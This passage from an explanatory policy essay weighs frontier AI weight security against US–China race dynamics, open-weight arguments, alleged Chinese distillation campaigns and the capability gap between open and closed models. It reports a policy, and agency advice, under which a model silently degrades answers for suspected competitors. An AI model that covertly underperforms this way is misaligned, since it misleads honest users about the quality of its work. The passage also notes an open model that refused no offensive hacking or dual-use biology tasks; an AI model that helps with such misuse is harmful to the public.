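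There is some evidence that the US and China share the narrower aim of keeping non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that the two governments discussed a protocol for this at their Beijing summit in May. Both camps can cite this, since the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was interested in the talks because America was ahead.

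### Does talk of theft feed the race?

Critics of Aschenbrenner object to his narrative as well as his remedies. Deogin (2024) argues in *Against Aschenbrenner* that treating AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. The post draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who blamed the twentieth century's failure to eliminate threats to humanity on the habit of treating them as threats to individual nations.

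The argument applies to weights. If officials see them as weapons that China is trying to steal, they have reason to classify research, vet staff and bring labs under state control, much as Aschenbrenner recommends. China may see these measures as preparation for conflict and respond in kind. Both countries would then find it harder to share safety research or admit inspectors, which an agreement to slow down would require.

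Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has not shown that a Chinese lead would bring military domination. One country might have the best model while the other had better factories, robots or drones. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act, and cites a report that it might respond by moving against Taiwan or disrupting the American AI effort. If so, effective weight security could be dangerous, because it could convince China that it had no chance of catching up.

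Shultz complains that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China don't worry about losing control of AI. That claim is Amodei's reason for thinking a Chinese lead would be less safe than an American one. If Chinese labs were equally careful, he would still fear how their government might use AI, but a theft would add less to the risk of an accident.

Harsh language about China is common in Washington. In June 2026 Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Two days earlier, Bessent had said that America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead.

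China's conduct in 2026 partly supports the critics. Its commerce ministry responded to Amodei's September essay within two days, and the headline of Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, sums up the response. But the requests Stan lists from the essay concern chips, chipmaking equipment, smuggling and remote access to data centres. A government has little ground to object to a foreign company securing its own files, so weight security may be one of the less provocative parts of Amodei's programme.

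The hostility did not prevent all cooperation. In the same month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Together with the May talks, this suggests that the two governments can work together on narrow problems even while trading accusations. But neither step slows the development of AI, and critics expect distrust to do the most damage to efforts to slow it. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) doubts that China would join a pause and thinks it has shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce America's advantage.

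China may also start guarding more of its own weights. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. That would weaken the complaint that secrecy is an American policy aimed at China, but each country would also see less of the other's best work.

Supporters of security have two good replies to the critics. One is that Chinese espionage began before the rhetoric about an AI race, so softer language would probably not end it. Lohn (2026), in testimony on Chinese hacking, traces the hacking back more than twenty years, to attacks on the US government and defence contractors, followed in 2009 by thefts of intellectual property from American technology companies. Lohn also recalls the hope, around the time of a meeting between Presidents Obama and Xi, that China might agree not to spy for commercial gain.

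The other reply is that easy theft also speeds up a race. A government has little reason to slow down for safety if it expects spies to erase its lead, and its rival has less reason to negotiate limits if it can steal the best model. Easy theft may also slow the race, because companies may invest less in models that others will copy. But the fear of falling behind could easily outweigh this effect, particularly if the stolen model can speed up the thief's research. Weight security is therefore worth having even for people who want a deal with China, provided that it leaves room for checking compliance.

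*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, urges the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification methods. Neither proposal requires a country to hand over its weights.

### What Washington has done about weights

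US policy has mixed safety with national advantage from the start. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful models to many countries. It applied to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and exempted open-weight models. The rule was officially meant to keep hostile users from getting help with weapons and cyberattacks, and to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies. In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It argued from national advantage, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with countries placed in a second tier.

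The title of the July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, makes its main purpose clear. The plan encouraged open-weight models and also directed agencies to work with AI companies on protection against hackers and insiders. It presented this protection as part of maintaining American leadership, although other parts dealt with dangerous uses of AI.

In June 2026, according to Goldstein, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models. Restricting who can use a model does not in itself make its weights harder to steal. Goldstein writes that the department cited national security concerns without defining them, so the stated purpose could be either safety or advantage. The order's scope does not settle which, because it exempted Americans, who can also be terrorists, and covered citizens of allied countries, whom a measure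 to keep China behind would not need to shut out.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in September 2026, had a clearer safety purpose, at least in the part that Amodei describes. He writes that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to his plan for embedded evaluators. Such evaluators could check a lab's security as well as its models, which would help because the public cannot inspect how labs store their weights.

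The main proposals in Congress are also about safety. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by early December. Amodei's November outline for legislation, as quoted by Lifland, would require companies to assess security risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. But none of the federal measures described here yet requires a lab to protect its weights to a particular standard.

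## Whether security concentrates power when AI spreads by other routes

The better a lab guards its weights, the fewer people can use the model except on the lab's terms. Some critics object to this control even when the lab means well. How much it matters depends on how long the lab's model stays ahead of the models available to everyone else, and rivals have several ways to catch up without stealing the weights.

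### The case for open weights

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued against licences for powerful models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), but most of his argument is about who holds the weights. He thought that a person with the full model has "far more power" than a customer of a restricted service, because that person can retrain the model, study its inner workings and use it for anything, including building the next model. He expected that if AI became very powerful, this difference would put a few companies beyond the control of the governments meant to regulate them.

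Howard also thought that secrecy would fail, because weights are only numbers and people who want them badly enough can get them through bribery, blackmail or hacking. The most powerful technology would then belong to whoever was rich enough to train it or unscrupulous enough to steal it. He preferred to regulate risky uses of AI and to let many people study the models, as they do with open-source software, so that more experts could find and counter threats.

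Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts more of the safety case. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he agrees that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But he objects that a handful of companies now decide who may work on the most capable models. As an example, he cites a policy that let Anthropic silently worsen its model's answers when a customer seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski thinks the company was wrong to assume the decision was its to make. "Good intentions are not a governance system," he writes. He wants a well-funded research commons where scientists could work near the frontier without joining a lab.

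A third complaint is about regulation. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say safety rules for open models could entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Security rules could do the same, because a large lab can spread the cost of isolated storage and vetted staff over billions in revenue, while a small one might have to give up. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying strict rules only to the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to train anyway.

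The dispute became heated in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter asking the US government not to restrict open weights, and Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, replied that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He added that stopping US businesses from using Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals.

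Amodei disagreed with the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, he worries that attackers will have the advantage in biology. Howard's comparison with open-source software works better for cyberattacks, where the same model that finds a flaw can often help fix it.

### Why a theft would not open up AI

A lab that guards its weights can still publish them later. It could protect a new model for a year, test it, and then release it to everyone. Without security, the lab could lose that choice because a thief could release the model first. Theft usually doesn't do much for the public either. A spy agency that steals a model has strong reasons to keep it secret, so the public would still be renting access while one more powerful organisation held the full model.

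This is one of the outcomes Howard feared, so his argument works poorly against security. If full access gives as much power as he says, it is important to keep it from thieves. His better point is that secrecy can't last, though so far it has lasted longer than he implied. In the three years since he wrote, no confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights has become public.

Publishing the weights would also leave much of the labs' power in place, because it would not give anyone chips. In 2023, Howard thought an organisation could join the leaders by spending about $100 million on training. Konwinski now puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks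 AI progress. A university with a free copy of the best model could usefully study and adapt it, but still could not train the next one.

The stricter RAND security levels do make it harder for a lab to give independent scientists the deep access that Konwinski wants, because they limit how many people can work with the weights and through what interfaces. The lab can still let outsiders run experiments on its own machines, but it decides which outsiders to admit.

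Some people who fear AI worry that securing weights could make the world less safe by protecting the income that funds AI development. They think leaks would cut the labs' profits, investors would then put less money into training, and AI would advance more slowly.

Kimi K3 offers a rough test of whether leaks would slow AI by cutting profits, since a cheap model that anyone can download threatens profits much as a public leak would. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes it as a near-frontier model that cost 40% less and put pressure on American labs' prices, their valuations and the case for spending hundreds of billions on data centres. Yet two months later Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer. Investment may take longer to respond, so leaks could still slow AI, but this evidence gives little reason to count on that. A thief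 who kept the model secret would not even lower prices. People who want to slow AI by making it less profitable could ask for a heavy tax on it, which would not give anyone a dangerous model.

### Copying a model through its answers

The main way to copy a closed model without its weights is distillation, or training another model on its answers. In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese firms of doing this: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

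The advisory alleges that the firms have taken billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allegedly got around bans on Chinese users through a grey market of "transfer stations", which forward requests and hide their origin, and by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it greatly shortened their development times.

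The public evidence for the accusation is limited. NSA, CISA and FBI list the American models that DeepSeek and Moonshot each used and the skills each company was after, but they provide no account records or samples of traffic. The dates for DeepSeek are also inconsistent. The agencies say it distilled a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have the period wrong. Either way, the list can't show how DeepSeek made the original R1.

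The companies that say they are the victims give more detailed numbers. In February 2026 Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to the law and national security publication Lawfare. Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, all between April 22 and June 5, to operators affiliated with Alibaba, so the February disclosure did not end the practice.

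SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 study by a Washington think tank, collects these figures and warns that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic attributes about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, roughly 0.3% of the total. DeepSeek may have relied more on other companies' models, and the counts cover different periods. But if 150,000 is anywhere near its full use of Claude, Claude's answers can explain only a small part of what DeepSeek achieved.

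CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes no reply to the advisory from any of the six firms. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, had answered an earlier version of the charge in July, when the White House science adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Xian pointed out that Fable 5 became public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The timing is a good argument against the idea that K3 is simply a copy of Fable 5, but a weaker one against the claim that Moonshot used some Fable 5 data, because two weeks might be enough to collect answers and use them in the last stage of training.

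Other experts whom Shen cites objected to the word "theft", since nobody holds copyright in a model's output. CyberScoop notes that American labs themselves face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers who say the labs trained on their work without permission. These points bear on whether distillation is wrong but don't affect how well it works.

Epoch AI gives the most useful independent estimate, though it stresses that the evidence is patchy. It concludes that distillation probably lets a developer reach a similar broad level of ability with several times less computing power. That would narrow a tenfold disadvantage in computing power but not close it. The amount of data needed is not much of an obstacle. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

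A distilled model can be weaker than its best scores suggest. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, and one with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%. On GPQA, a hard science test, it scored 49.1% against R1's 71.5%. Narrow skills seem to transfer more easily than broad knowledge. Epoch AI adds that strong reasoning usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own trial and error, so a developer copying another's model still has to do much of the work itself.

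### How fast the ideas spread

Rivals can also learn how a model was made. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to obtain this knowledge, compared with the 38 that RAND's earlier study listed for weights. It draws on a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts, who thought that attacks through people were highly feasible even for weak attackers. Some of the most important ideas in AI are short enough to explain over the phone, so an employee can give away a valuable one in a conference talk or a conversation at a party.

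Even without leaks, developers keep finding cheaper ways to train models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the requirement falls to about an eighth in two years. If the trend continued and chip prices stayed the same, a training run that cost $78 million, as GPT-4's reportedly did, would cost just under $10 million two years later.

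This limits what secrecy can do about any danger that arises once models reach a fixed level of ability. Suppose a model becomes able to help an amateur make a known biological weapon. Perfect security would keep that model away from terrorists, but within a few years many more organisations could afford to train an equally capable one, and some might publish it. Security would delay the danger, which would be useful only if somebody used the time to develop vaccines, screening of DNA orders or other defences.

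A lead over a rival is different, because the leader keeps improving too. Cheaper training helps the leader as much as the follower, and perhaps more, since the leader has more chips. A lab can therefore stay ahead for years even though others soon match each of its models.

### How far behind the open models are

The gap between open and closed models roughly measures how long a guarded model's capabilities stay exclusive. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index of many benchmarks, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

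The gap in cybersecurity is larger. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October 2026 the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, based on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimates that slightly older open models were four to seven months behind. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed.

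These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can raise a model's public scores by tuning it to questions they have seen, and distillation may inflate those scores further, so three months is probably near the low end of the range for the true gap.

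A rough calculation suggests that these gaps are about what one would expect without any theft of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. If a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power matched that growth and improved its methods at the historical rate, its effective computing power would rise about 14-fold a year, and it would reach the leader's present position in about ten months. If distillation cut the initial disadvantage from tenfold to threefold, catching up would take about five months. Other assumptions could give the same answer, but stolen weights are not needed to explain why Chinese models are so close.

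For misuse, the follower's safeguards matter as much as its ability. GLM-5.2, one of the models that AISI tested, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets a warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody can now keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. That may be right about last year's abilities, but if defenders have the best model six months before most criminals do, they can fix many of the flaws the model finds, provided that software companies act quickly.

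### What a thief would still gain

Stealing a model has advantages over distilling one. The thief gets all of the model's abilities at once, including those its developer trained it not to show customers, and pays nothing to train it. RAND also notes that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. Stolen research insights can improve every later model a thief builds, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use them. A criminal group with modest resources would therefore usually be better off with the weights.

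Theft helps rivals most when a lab has not released the model. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, and Epoch AI lists this as one reason followers may fail to keep up. The measured gaps also compare open models with released closed ones, so they leave out models that labs use only internally. Theft might save a rival a few months if thousands of customers can already use the model, but it could save much more if the lab keeps the model for its own research.

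Both sides of the dispute tend to overlook how closely the benefits of security are tied to its drawbacks. If abilities spread within months, guarding the weights adds only a little safety, and a company can't build much of a monopoly on a model that others will soon match. If they spread slowly, security keeps dangerous abilities rare for longer but also gives the lab more power over everyone who needs its model. So critics who call secrecy futile because models leak and spread anyway should not also expect it to give a few companies lasting control. It is also inconsistent for supporters to promise years of protection and deny that this would concentrate power.

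By Epoch's measures, open models are further behind in cybersecurity than they are overall, so security may currently protect a dangerous ability for somewhat longer than it protects the labs' general business. If that difference is real, labs could try to widen it by withholding or filtering dangerous answers while selling ordinary ones without restriction. A rival could then distil the model's skill at writing reports but learn less about attacking power grids.

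Measures against distillation could shift the balance much more than better security for the weights, because they affect every customer whom the lab suspects of becoming a competitor, not only people who try to take the weights. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise labs to look for suspicious customers and "subtly alter responses" to make them less useful for training. This closely resembles the Anthropic policy that Konwinski criticised. If it works, dangerous abilities will spread more slowly, but so will cheap competition, and some honest researchers will get worse answers without knowing why.
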